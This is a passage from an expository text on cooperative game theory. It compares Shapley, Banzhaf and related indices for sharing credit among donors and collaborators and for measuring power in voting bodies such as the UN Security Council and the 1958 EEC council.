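|---|---|---|
| Discounted Shapley values | Null player | The discount factor d |
| Egalitarian Shapley values | Null player | The weight on equal division |
| Solidarity value | Null player | Nothing |
| Weighted Shapley values | Symmetry | A weight for each player |
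| Owen value | Symmetry between players in different groups | The groups |
| Cohesion-sensitive values, before rescaling | Symmetry and efficiency | The cohesion of each coalition, and b |
| Cohesion-sensitive indices, after rescaling | Symmetry and additivity | The cohesion of each coalition, and b |

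## Credit for a joint achievement, and what happens when players merge or split

People who ask "how much of this was due to me?" may want to claim a fair share of the credit or to decide what to do next. Arguments about charitable giving often mix these two purposes. Charitable giving is also a good test case for the rules, because donors, charities and governments often achieve nothing without one another.

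### Two donors and a shared project

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find out where their money and time do the most good. They usually measure a donation by its counterfactual impact, which is its leave-one-out value. Sempere argued in *Shapley values* (2019) that they should use the Shapley value instead.

The main example has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a leave-one-out value of 15 because P needs both donations, so their values sum to 30 for a result of 15. If Alice gives to Q and Bob to R, each has a leave-one-out value of 10 and the result is 20. Donors who compare 15 with 10 will prefer P, although Q and R together do more good. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if both give to P and 10 if they fund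 Q and R, so donors who compare Shapley values will prefer the better outcome.

Leave-one-out values can also add up to less than the total value. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have done it without the other, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere treats harm in the same way. If ten people each publish a copy of a harmful AI model and the first copy does all the damage, each has a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of a tenth of the damage.

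Leave-one-out values are clearly no use for sharing out credit. The claim that they mislead donors is weaker, because the total good depends on what both donors do:

| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

If Bob gives to R, Alice does the most good by giving to Q, and leave-one-out reasoning leads her to that choice. She would choose P only if she expected Bob to choose it. Comparing 15 with 10 mixes two situations in which Bob does different things. The danger is that each donor expects the other to choose P. Neither can then do better by switching alone, so they stay at 15 when they could have had 20.

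### What leave-one-out is good for

The leave-one-out value tells one person what a choice changes when everyone else's behaviour is fixed. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes a reply in which the philosopher Toby Ord makes this point. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can either complete P, which produces 15 units of value, or fund Q, which produces 10. A simple application of the Shapley value credits her with 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so she would choose Q and produce 5 fewer units. Ord suggested sharing credit only among people whose decisions are still open and treating settled decisions as part of the circumstances. Alice would then be the only player, and her Shapley value would equal her leave-one-out value.

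Sempere objects that this advice rewards people who commit early. If Bob loves P for family reasons, he can fund it first and draw Alice's money away from Q. If she refuses to follow him, she gives up 5 units now but may deter such moves later. Refusing therefore makes the most sense for a foundation that gives every year alongside partners who watch its choices, and little sense for someone who gives only once.

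*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends leave-one-out more firmly as a guide to choices, and attacks the view that each helper should count only a share of the total. Suppose you can either ask someone to tell a friend to pull three children out of ponds, or buy a rope and pull out two yourself. Dividing three lives among three people gives you one, so the shared view favours the rope, and one more child drowns. The shared view also makes paying a person to deliver medicine half as good as paying a robot, since only the person takes a share. The Shapley value has the same odd consequence if robots do not count as players.

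In a harder case, four people can save 100 lives together, if all of them take part, or 50 lives each on their own. If the other three would also work alone when one leaves, leaving saves 200 lives, and leave-one-out reasoning recommends it. If the others would stay regardless, joining saves 100 lives and leaving saves only 50, so joining is right. But four people who all expect the others to stay will save 100 lives when they could have saved 200. Leave-one-out reasoning cannot fix this, because each person has chosen correctly given what they expect, so they have to talk to each other.

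Leave-one-out is also a poor guide to blame. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed, neither made a difference to whether the victim died. Petersson explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that the philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this to reject the idea that only an act's own effects can make it wrong.

### Should a share of credit guide a choice?

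David Manheim argues in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that people who count only their counterfactual impact end up competing with potential partners. They try to get others to pay instead of working with them to do the most good in total. One of his examples is the three COVID-19 vaccines that Western regulators authorised at about the same time. In hindsight, each added little to the other two. Beforehand, if each team had an independent 50% chance of success, each had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance of at least one success is 87.5%. Funders who valued each team at 12.5% might therefore pay for none of them.

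But the 12.5% assumes that the other two teams go ahead, so it cannot justify all three giving up. An example from the discussion below the post tests the alternative, with success worth 8 and each attempt costing 2.

| Teams that try | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Cost | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Net result | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the three-team game each team has a Shapley value of 1/3. If every team takes part whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three try and the net result is 1, whereas two teams would achieve 2. Each team's leave-one-out value is −1, so the result would improve if one team dropped out, but if all three dropped out it would be 0. Manheim conceded in the discussion that the Shapley value is the wrong tool for such decisions, but still held that organisations badly misjudge how others will respond to them.

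A more careful use of the Shapley value avoids the error. If player i's choice affects only v(N), the worth of the grand coalition, then i's value changes by 1/n of the change in v(N), because the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/n to i's contribution to the coalition of all the others. If one team stays out, the net result rises from 1 to 2 and each team's Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

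Sempere does a similar calculation for a rescue that Parfit described. You can join three others to save 100 people, or save 50 people alone, and the others can save nobody without you. Your Shapley value is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't, so you should join. But the gap of 12.5 is a quarter of the 50 extra lives, and comparing 100 with 50 gives the same answer. If you apply the Shapley value correctly to a choice, it ranks the options as the totals do, so it adds nothing. The vaccine example also contradicts Sempere's 2019 claim that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together maximise the good they do.

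Shares of credit are still useful for dividing a prize or a bonus. Sempere himself later warned against confusing several uses of the value, including coordinating a group, punishing somebody and dividing the spoils. Dividing the spoils raises the problem of deciding who counts as one player.

### The professor and the student

A professor and a student produce a result worth 12 that neither could have produced alone. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give them 6 each. If we instead count the professor as two players who are both necessary, perhaps one who had the idea and one who ran the laboratory, the amounts change even though the work is the same.

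| Players who make up the professor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: professor, student | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 9, 3 | 9.6, 2.4 |
| Banzhaf: professor, student | 6, 6 | 6, 3 | 4.5, 1.5 | 3, 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out: student | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the professor is split into two players, each of the three players has a Shapley value of 4 and a Banzhaf value of 3. The professor's Banzhaf total stays at 6, as 2-efficiency guarantees, but the student's value falls from 6 to 3 and the overall total falls to 9. If the professor is split into three or more players, the professor's total changes too, because 2-efficiency covers only two players who merge into one. The ratio between the professor and the student is the same under both rules, so the Banzhaf value is no better than the Shapley value for comparing them. Only the student's leave-one-out value does not change, because regrouping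 the other players does not affect the outcome with or without the student.

Sempere gives invented but plausible numbers for a vaccination campaign. An Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. The charity's cost per vaccination depends on the rule for assigning credit and on how many players we divide the government into.

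| | Government as one player | Government as ten necessary agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Shapley | $0.40 | $2.20 |
| Banzhaf | $0.40 | about $205 |

Under both Shapley calculations, the charity looks better than the government agencies because the agencies pay $17 to $18 per vaccination. But donors usually compare charities that work with different partners, and a shared-credit figure would then favour the charity with fewer listed partners.

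Counting players also leaves out how much each one puts in. Sempere imagines that Peter hears about a project and phones Anna, who then supplies all the money and labour. In a second case, Pamela phones Anna, but also pays half the cost and does half the work. If the call is necessary in both cases, Peter and Pamela have the same Shapley value, because the coalition worths are identical in the two games.

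### Why no rule solves the problem

No symmetric rule can both divide the whole result (efficiency) and give a merged pair the sum of what its two members got before (2-efficiency). Suppose a rule did, and take a game in which three players earn 1 only if all of them take part. By symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/3, so any two of them get 2/3 together. If two of them merge, the new game has two players who earn 1 only if both take part, and by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/2. But by 2-efficiency the merged player should get 2/3. The proof does not use additivity or the null player axiom, so giving them up would not help.

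Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, prove that a rule that divides v(N) and ignores players' names can prevent gains from merging or from splitting, but not both, even if it has to cover only convex games. Equal division never rewards merging, but it rewards splitting. Giving everything to the player who earns most alone never rewards splitting in superadditive games, but few groups would accept it.

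The Shapley value does not always discourage merging or splitting. When two players merge, their joint share of the dividend shrinks in every coalition of three or more that contains them both, so they lose if those dividends are positive and gain if they are negative. In one of Knudsen and Østerdal's examples, three players earn 1 alone, 2 in pairs and, say, 6 together. Two of them get a total of 4 if they stay separate but 3.5 if they merge, because their share of the three-player dividend of 3 falls from two thirds to one half. The two helpers in the project gain by merging because the three-player dividend there is negative.

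### Splitting a vote

In weighted voting, a member with several votes can split them between two identities, such as two accounts on a website or two political parties. If the group divides money according to voting power, this is profitable when the two identities together get more than the member did before. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies how much a member can gain this way. In its simplest examples, one of three voters with two votes each splits into two voters with one vote each. Before the split, every voter has a third of the power.

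| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik total after the split | Normalised Banzhaf total after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If the quota is 6, both halves are needed, so each gets a full share. If the quota is 5, one half is enough, so the halves are substitutes and lose by splitting.

When one of n voters splits in two, the halves' combined Shapley–Shubik index is at most 2n/(n + 1) times the original voter's index, which is less than double. For any order of the other voters and any position in it where the undivided voter would be pivotal, one order of the original body puts the voter there, and at most 2n orders of the enlarged body put a pivotal half there. The enlarged body has n + 1 times as many orders, which gives the bound. The combined index is at least 2/(n + 1) times the original, and both bounds can be reached. For the normalised Banzhaf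 index, the factor lies between 1/n and 2.

When a voter splits in two, the halves' combined absolute Banzhaf index equals the original voter's, a property called 2-efficiency. Their combined normalised index can still change because the other voters' absolute indices change. Suppose one voter has two votes, four voters have one vote each, and a motion needs five votes to pass. If the large voter splits, the two halves keep a combined absolute index of 5/16, but each of the other voters falls from 3/16 to 5/32. The large voter's share of the normalised index therefore rises from 5/17 to a combined 1/3, while its share of the Shapley–Shubik index falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

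Aziz and colleagues also prove that checking whether any profitable split exists is NP-hard for both indices, so probably no fast method works in all cases. This is only weak protection against such splits, since a fast method does exist when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in many voting bodies.

### Counting actions instead of people

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, use the Banzhaf index to measure how much each person contributed to something that has already happened. They start from a test in legal theory, under which an action is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of things that actually happened and were together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose three people lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single lifter was necessary, but each was a necessary part of some sufficient pair, so all three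 are causes.

Braham and van Hees measure an action's degree of causation by counting the sufficient sets in which it is necessary and dividing by the total count for all actions. This is the normalised Banzhaf index of a game whose players are the actions that people performed. They reject the Shapley–Shubik index because it relies on additivity, whereas combining two games creates a different set of causal relations, so the causal shares need not add up.

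Counting only what actually happened distinguishes a helper who worked from one who was only on call, which the coalition worths alone cannot do. If B did the work while C was only on call, C performed no action, so A and B each have a share of 1/2. If all three took part, A's share is 3/5 and B and C have 1/5 each.

They also show that the shares of credit depend on which sets we count. Suppose a motion passes if voter 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four voters do, and all five vote for it. If we count only sufficient sets with no superfluous members, voter 1 gets 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13, although voter 1 could have passed the motion alone. If we instead count, for each voter, every sufficient set in which their vote is necessary, voter 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

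Mergers cause problems here too. If three firms each dump a different poison into a river, and any one of the poisons would have killed the fish, each firm has a share of 1/3. If firm 1 buys firm 3 and dumps both poisons, each of the two remaining firms has a share of 1/2, although the river contains the same poisons as before. Braham and van Hees therefore calculate shares for the separate actions and add them up for each firm, which gives firm 1 a share of 2/3. If a professor performed two necessary actions and a student performed one, the method gives the professor 2/3 and the student 1/3.

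The method makes credit independent of who owns the actions, but we still have to decide what counts as one action. This is easy when everyone contributes the same thing. If firm 1 dumps 2 litres of a poison and firm 2 half a litre, and one litre kills the fish, we can count each half-litre as one action and get shares of 4/5 and 1/5. It is harder when the contributions have no common unit, such as a professor's idea and a student's laboratory work.

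A person's share of causation can also differ from their share of blame. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the killing of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have stopped it, stays silent. The two officers have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible. Somebody who votes for a harmful motion that would have passed anyway may have no causal share and still deserve blame.

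Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, doubt that causation comes in degrees. They imagine that one of them had the guiding idea, another put in most of the hours on work that anybody could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Each comes first on a different measure, and they see no reason to call one of these measures the degree of causation. We could base thanks, blame or further duties directly on the ideas, hours or words. The Banzhaf index could still answer a narrower question, such as how often an action was necessary, but their objection counts against treating that answer as the amount of credit somebody deserves. A hiring committee would probably learn more about the professor and the student from a plain statement of who did what than from either 6 and 6 or 8 and 4.

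## Measuring power in voting bodies

The professor's share of the credit depended on how many players we took the professor to be. A voting body avoids that difficulty, because its rules name the members and state which combinations of votes pass a motion. People have long questioned whether votes measure power. In 1787 Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution, feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted together. He made a rough attempt to measure power separately from seats. Felsenthal and Machover find that his fear was unfounded, since the Banzhaf indices of the thirteen blocs would have been almost exactly proportional to their seats. In smaller bodies, a member's share of the power can differ greatly from its share of the votes.

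### Votes and the pivotal voter

In a weighted voting game, each member has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a fixed quota. Suppose A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the quota is 51. A can pass a motion with either of the others, but B and C together have only 50. The winning coalitions are the same as in the project that needs A and one helper, so B has no more power with 49 votes than C has with one.

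The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of a simple game. Members declare their support in a random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. A member's index is the share of all orders in which that member is pivotal. The game is the project with every worth divided by 12, so the project's Shapley values of 8, 2 and 2 become indices of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

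If the votes are instead 48, 37 and 15 and a simple majority wins, any two members can win together, so all three have equal power. Napel (2017) gives this example in *Voting Power* and adds that some rules, such as the procedure for amending the Canadian constitution, cannot be expressed as weights. Both indices still apply to such rules because they require only the list of winning coalitions.

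In 1954 Shapley and Shubik wrote that any other scheme for assigning power would lead to "logical inconsistency". Felsenthal and Machover call this false, because Shapley's uniqueness proof needs additivity, which does not suit voting games. Dubey gave a correct uniqueness proof for simple games in 1975, using the transfer axiom. The Banzhaf index also satisfies that axiom, so another condition is needed to distinguish it from the Shapley-Shubik index.

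Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, uses the condition that a member's index equals the average of that member's indices in the games with one player missing. This need only hold for one game without veto players on each set of players. In a committee of three under majority rule, a member's index is 1/2 if either of the others leaves, because the remaining two must agree, and 0 if that member leaves. The average of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 is 1/3, which is the Shapley–Shubik index in the full committee, whereas the Banzhaf index there is 1/2.

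### Three voting bodies

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members with a veto and ten elected members. Under the usual simplification, a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. Napel expresses this as seven votes for each permanent member, one for each elected member and a quota of 39.

The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, used weighted votes from 1958. Banzhaf analysed the county board of Nassau County, New York, in the 1965 article that introduced his index.

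| Body and quota | Members | Votes each | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 39 | Permanent | 7 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.167 |
| | Elected | 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| EEC 1958, 12 | France, Germany, Italy | 4 | 0.233 | 0.313 | 0.238 |
| | Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.143 |
| | Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nassau County, 16 | Hempstead (two supervisors) | 9 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
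| | North Hempstead | 7 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| | Oyster Bay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Glen Cove, Long Beach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luxembourg's power is zero because its vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. That was impossible, since every other country had an even number of votes. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about how countries vote, so objections to the probabilities behind the indices don't affect it.

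When Nassau County cut Hempstead's votes from 24 to 18, the total fell from 36 to 30, but the county kept the old majority of 19. Banzhaf mistakenly took the quota to be a simple majority of the 30 votes. Any two of the three largest votes would then have decided every outcome, and he objected that this left 16% of the population without any power. With a quota of 19, the Shapley–Shubik indices are 0.3 for each Hempstead supervisor, 0.183 each for North Hempstead and Oyster Bay, and 0.017 for each of the two smallest places. Everyone therefore has some power, but Oyster Bay has as much with three votes as North Hempstead has with seven, which supports Banzhaf's general point that votes are a poor guide to power.

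The two indices agree closely in Nassau County and in the EEC once we normalise the Banzhaf figures, but they disagree sharply in the Security Council. A permanent member has about 10 times the power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index and about 105 times on the Shapley–Shubik index. An elected member is decisive only when exactly eight others are in favour, while a permanent member is most likely to be decisive when nearly all the others are. Coalitions of 12 or more of the other 14 members carry a fifth of the Shapley weight but less than 1% of the Banzhaf weight. The relative power of permanent and elected members therefore depends on how common near-unanimity is.

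The simplified reading also leaves out abstention. Under the actual rule, a resolution needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against, so nine elected members could pass one while all five permanent members abstained. The table therefore probably understates the elected members' power. Felsenthal and Machover report that nearly all writers on voting power misstated this rule until the 1990s.

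Penrose's work implies that mismatches between voting weight and power should fade in large bodies. As the number of voters grows, the ratio between two voters' Banzhaf indices approaches the ratio between their weights, subject to certain conditions. Small councils are harder to design. Kurz (2014), in *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees*, studies how to find a voting rule that produces a chosen distribution of power. Suppose a designer wants one member to have 3/4 of the power, another 1/4 and everyone else none. Kurz proves that for any simple game, however many members it has, the absolute differences between the normalised Banzhaf indices and this target add up to at least 1/8.

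### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power (influence over the outcome) from P-power (an expected share of a prize), and this distinction explains much of the dispute over which index to use. They show that influence can have a price by imagining that you will gain £1 million if a bill passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and that you know nothing about the voters' views. If a member offers to sell you their vote, the most you should pay is £1 million times that member's Banzhaf index.

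With votes of 50, 49 and 1, the bill passes with probability 3/8, so you expect to lose £250,000. If you control A's vote, it passes with probability 3/4 and you expect to gain £500,000. A's vote is therefore worth £750,000 to you, and B's and C's are worth £250,000 each. By the same measure, Luxembourg's vote in 1958 was worth nothing.

The idea of a prize fits a coalition government with cabinet posts to hand out, but not every vote. Members who vote in secret cannot easily reward one another for keeping a bargain. Some rules let two separate groups both win, as when a minority of a parliament can set up an inquiry, and the two groups cannot both take the whole prize. Coleman's objection also applies, since a Security Council resolution produces no spoils to divide. Felsenthal and Machover consider the Shapley–Shubik index the most reasonable measure of prize power, but doubt that anyone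 can define prize power coherently, because no convincing general theory predicts how three or more players bargain.

### Straffin's criterion

The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index can measure a member's influence, so influence alone does not settle the choice between them. He supposed that each member votes yes with an unknown probability, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and compared two assumptions about these probabilities.

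- Independence: each member has their own probability, unrelated to anybody else's. Every vote is then a separate coin toss, and a member's chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf index.
- Homogeneity: all members share one probability, because they judge proposals by a common standard. A member's chance of being decisive is then the Shapley–Shubik index.

Independent voting and voting by a common standard are the two models behind the semivalue formula, where p is the probability of a yes vote. If A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, A's chance of being decisive is 3/4 under independence and 2/3 under a common standard, because a common standard makes it more likely that B and C both vote no. The Coleman–Shapley index would correspond to a common probability that never exceeds 1/2.

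Straffin advised using the Shapley–Shubik index when members share a standard and the Banzhaf index when they do not. We can also combine the two. If A and B share a standard and C is independent, the chances of being decisive are 3/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/6 for C. C is decisive only when A and B disagree, which they do less often because they share a standard.

Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity makes voters behave like identical clones, so the result no longer depends on the rules alone. But independence is also an assumption about voters. Both assumptions treat all voters alike, and they differ in whether one member's vote tells us anything about another's. If we know nothing about a new committee, independence seems to me the better assumption for measuring I-power, but I prefer it less strongly for large electorates, where we have evidence.

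### Coin tosses and real elections

The independence assumption matters most in two-stage elections, where citizens elect a representative or carry a state and the winners then vote in a council or an electoral college. A citizen's influence is the chance that their vote decides the constituency multiplied by the chance that the constituency decides the final vote. If n citizens each vote by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one of them decides the constituency is about 0.8 divided by the square root of n. Citizens of a constituency with four times as many voters therefore have half the chance of deciding it. If that constituency also has four times as many votes in the council, its citizens have about twice the influence of citizens in the smaller constituencies.

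This reasoning led Penrose to his square-root rule, under which a country's votes should grow with the square root of its population. It also led Banzhaf to claim that the US Electoral College favours citizens of large states.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing assumption on election results. If people voted by coin toss, winning margins, as a percentage of the vote, would be proportional to the size of the electorate raised to the power −0.5. For US presidential elections by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. State legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections also gave powers closer to 0 than to −0.5. Large electorates are therefore only slightly more likely than small ones to have a close result.

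Election results depart from the coin-tossing model because votes move together. Gelman and colleagues subtracted the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled the congressional districts among the states at random, which also removed state and regional patterns. The exponent in the shuffled data was −0.494, close to the −0.5 that coin tossing predicts.

If one country has 100 times the population of another, the square-root rule gives it 10 times as many votes. In the real data, the chance that a vote is decisive falls roughly with the 0.9th power of the electorate's size, which would justify about 63 times as many. Gelman and colleagues conclude that allocating votes in proportion to population is basically fair, and that the square-root rule is unfair to people in large constituencies.

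Defenders reply that an a priori measure should describe the rules and ignore how people happen to vote. Napel points out that such a measure can identify who gains from a change of rules, even if it cannot predict a particular vote. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should not depend on temporary political patterns, and nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes for being far from the national median. But they argue that an a priori model should still be right on average, and that treating all voters equally does not require assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely.

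This answer is convincing for large electorates. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, had already noted that every power index depends on a statistical model of voting. Straffin's common standard, one alternative, gives each of n equal voters an index of 1/n, which is much closer to the observed pattern than the square-root formula. The index can still misstate the probability that a single vote is decisive. For example, that probability is about 10/n if a party's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. However, only the ratio matters for comparing constituencies.

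The election data cover voting inside each constituency. A council of six or fifteen members may or may not show the same correlations, so the data do not refute the Banzhaf index for such a council.

### What members want

Another objection is that power depends on preferences, which both indices leave out. If A and B, with 50 and 49 votes, always vote alike, C's vote never matters, although C's Banzhaf index is 1/4. In a 1999 symposium on power indices and the European Union, some political scientists proposed "strategic" measures that take members' positions into account. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) replied that these measures are a natural generalisation of Banzhaf's. Both kinds measure how often a member could change the outcome, but with different probabilities for the others' votes. The cohesion weights used for the German parties also take preferences into account.

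A measure that includes preferences is better for predicting who will matter in the current parliament but worse for judging a constitution, because positions change while the rules remain. An a priori index of 1/4 for C means only that, under the rules, C would be decisive in a quarter of the possible divisions among the others, not that C is influential today.

### Paradoxes of size and new members

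A bloc can have less power than its members had separately, which is called the paradox of size. Under the 1958 rules, the Banzhaf indices of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 13/16. If the three always voted together, the bloc would have 10 votes and could win with either Italy or the Netherlands. This is A's position in the project, so the bloc would have a lower Banzhaf index of 3/4. The same merger would raise their Shapley–Shubik total from 0.617 to 0.667.

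Felsenthal and Machover reply that influence, unlike money, cannot be added up across people, so a lower total need not mean that anyone has lost influence. Suppose five people vote by majority, and three of them agree to vote as a bloc, settling their position by majority among themselves. Their indices were 3/8 each, or 9/8 in total, and the bloc's index is only 1. But the bloc always wins, and each member decides its vote half the time, so each member's influence has risen from 3/8 to 1/2.

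More oddly, normalisation can make a voter's index fall when it gains a vote. In a body with a quota of 11, one voter has 6 votes, another has 5 and five others have 1 each. If the largest voter takes over one small voter's vote, its normalised Banzhaf index falls from 11/23 to 17/36. In 1995 Felsenthal and Machover took this as a reason to reject the normalised index. They later withdrew the conclusion because the voter's absolute index rises from 33/64 to 34/64. Its normalised index falls because the absolute index of each remaining small voter doubles, from 1/64 to 1/32.

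The paradox of new members is that an existing member can gain power when someone joins. Suppose three members have 3, 1 and 1 votes and decide by simple majority, so the first is a dictator. A fourth member joins with 2 votes, and the majority rises from 3 to 4. Each member with 1 vote now has a Banzhaf index of 1/4 instead of 0, although their share of the votes has fallen from a fifth to a seventh. The gain is real because the first member can no longer decide alone.

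When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the EEC in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1/17 to 2/58, but its Banzhaf index rose from 0 to about 0.02. The weights and the quota also changed, and Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains mostly to blunders in allocating weights.

A further paradox counts against the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose motions in the committee with votes of 50, 49 and 1 also need the approval of an outside president. This doesn't change how A and B stand relative to each other, so we might expect the ratio of their indices to stay the same. The Banzhaf indices halve, to 3/8 and 1/8, so their ratio remains three to one. The Shapley–Shubik indices become 5/12 and 1/12, so their ratio rises from four to one to five to one. In other committees, adding a second chamber can even reverse the order of two members. In a 1998 paper with William Zwicker,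 Felsenthal and Machover concluded that this apparently genuine defect might disqualify the index even as a measure of prize power, although they still see no better candidate.

### Counting only coalitions without spare members

Some indices are based on minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves, rather than on marginal contributions. They follow the political scientist William Riker's argument that winners who divide a prize will expel anyone they do not need. John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed such an index in 1978. It assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, all are equally likely, and the members of each divide the prize equally. If A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes and 51 are needed to win, the minimal winning coalitions are AB and AC, so A gets 1/2 and B and C get 1/4 each.

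Manfred Holler's Public Good index (1982) counts the minimal winning coalitions each member belongs to and rescales the counts to add up to 1. In *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025) describe Felsenthal's stricter index, which assumes that only the winning coalitions with the fewest members form. They extend it to cases where members belong to fixed groups and apply it to the International Monetary Fund.

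These indices can give a member with more votes less power. Suppose five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and the quota is 51.

| Index | 35 votes | 20 votes | 15 votes (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| Banzhaf, normalised | 0.440 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
| Public Good | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Felsenthal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

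The member with 20 votes belongs to only two minimal winning coalitions, while each member with 15 votes belongs to three. Yet the member with 20 votes could replace any of them in any winning coalition, and the coalition would still win. Felsenthal's index does not rank the members with 15 votes above the member with 20 here, but it gives those three members zero power, although each is decisive in 3 of the 16 possible divisions among the others.

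In *An Axiomated Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*, Deegan and Packel dropped the assumption of equal likelihood and made the probabilities of the minimal winning coalitions a parameter. They also give a dual family based on minimal blocking coalitions. If each additional member makes a coalition half as likely, for example, the indices in the table become 0.364, 0.205 and 0.144, and the order is right again. As the penalty for size grows, the result approaches Felsenthal's index. The parameter has a clear meaning, but choosing it requires a theory of which coalitions form, which the original index lacked.

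The families also lose the transfer axiom. Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and Fiestras-Janeiro, in *Power Indices and Minimal Winning Coalitions in Simple Games*, describe what replaces it for the Deegan–Packel index. When two games are combined and all their minimal winning coalitions remain minimal, a member's index is the average of the indices in the two games, weighted by the number of such coalitions in each. Winning coalitions that are not minimal do not affect the index. When A, B and C all support a motion, only A can defeat it by withdrawing, which is why A has more than half the power on the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices but exactly half on the Deegan–Packel index.

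Holler's index also has a problem of justification, which Machover raises in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* using the distinction between influence and payoff. If the benefit of winning is a public good that nobody has to share, the winners have no reason to expel a member whose votes they do not need, so the argument for counting only minimal coalitions fails.

Ron Johnston's 1978 index came from the same confusion. He had used the Banzhaf index, and the political scientist Michael Laver objected that it gave a party a full point for each coalition the party could destroy, however many other members could do the same. Johnston then divided one point per coalition equally among the members who could destroy it. For votes of 50, 49 and 1, this gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the Shapley–Shubik index, as Kurz's calculation for an equivalent game shows. Felsenthal and Machover find no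 coherent justification for the change, because it adjusts a measure of influence as if it were a division of money.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that compared such indices with actual bargaining. Subjects controlled blocks of votes and traded support in supervised online chat rooms, which were designed to remove other political forces. Two standard indices reflected the power that the blocks conferred, while other indices and a measure simply proportional to votes did not. The result supports using a standard index when members trade support, but it does not apply to votes in which nobody bargains.

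## Computing the values

The voting bodies in the last section are small enough to work out exactly. In general, an exact value needs the worth of every coalition, because a player may matter in any of them. That means about a million worths for 20 players and about a million billion for 50. This number is the same for every semivalue, since each is a weighted average of the same size profile, but the amount of computation also depends on the formula used. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) reports that computing the Shapley–Shubik indices of a 13-player game took about an hour on a standard PC. The definition of the index averages over all 13! orders, about 6.2 billion, whereas the subset formula needs only 8,192 worths.

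### Weighted voting games

Probably no fast method computes the Banzhaf or Shapley–Shubik index for every weighted voting game, even though such a game takes only n vote counts and a quota to write down. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, set out proofs that computing either index is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting the candidates that pass a quick test, such as the coalitions that a member turns from losing to winning. A fast method for one #P-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra also prove that it is hard to decide which of two voting games gives a member more power, a comparison an airline might want to make before joining an alliance.

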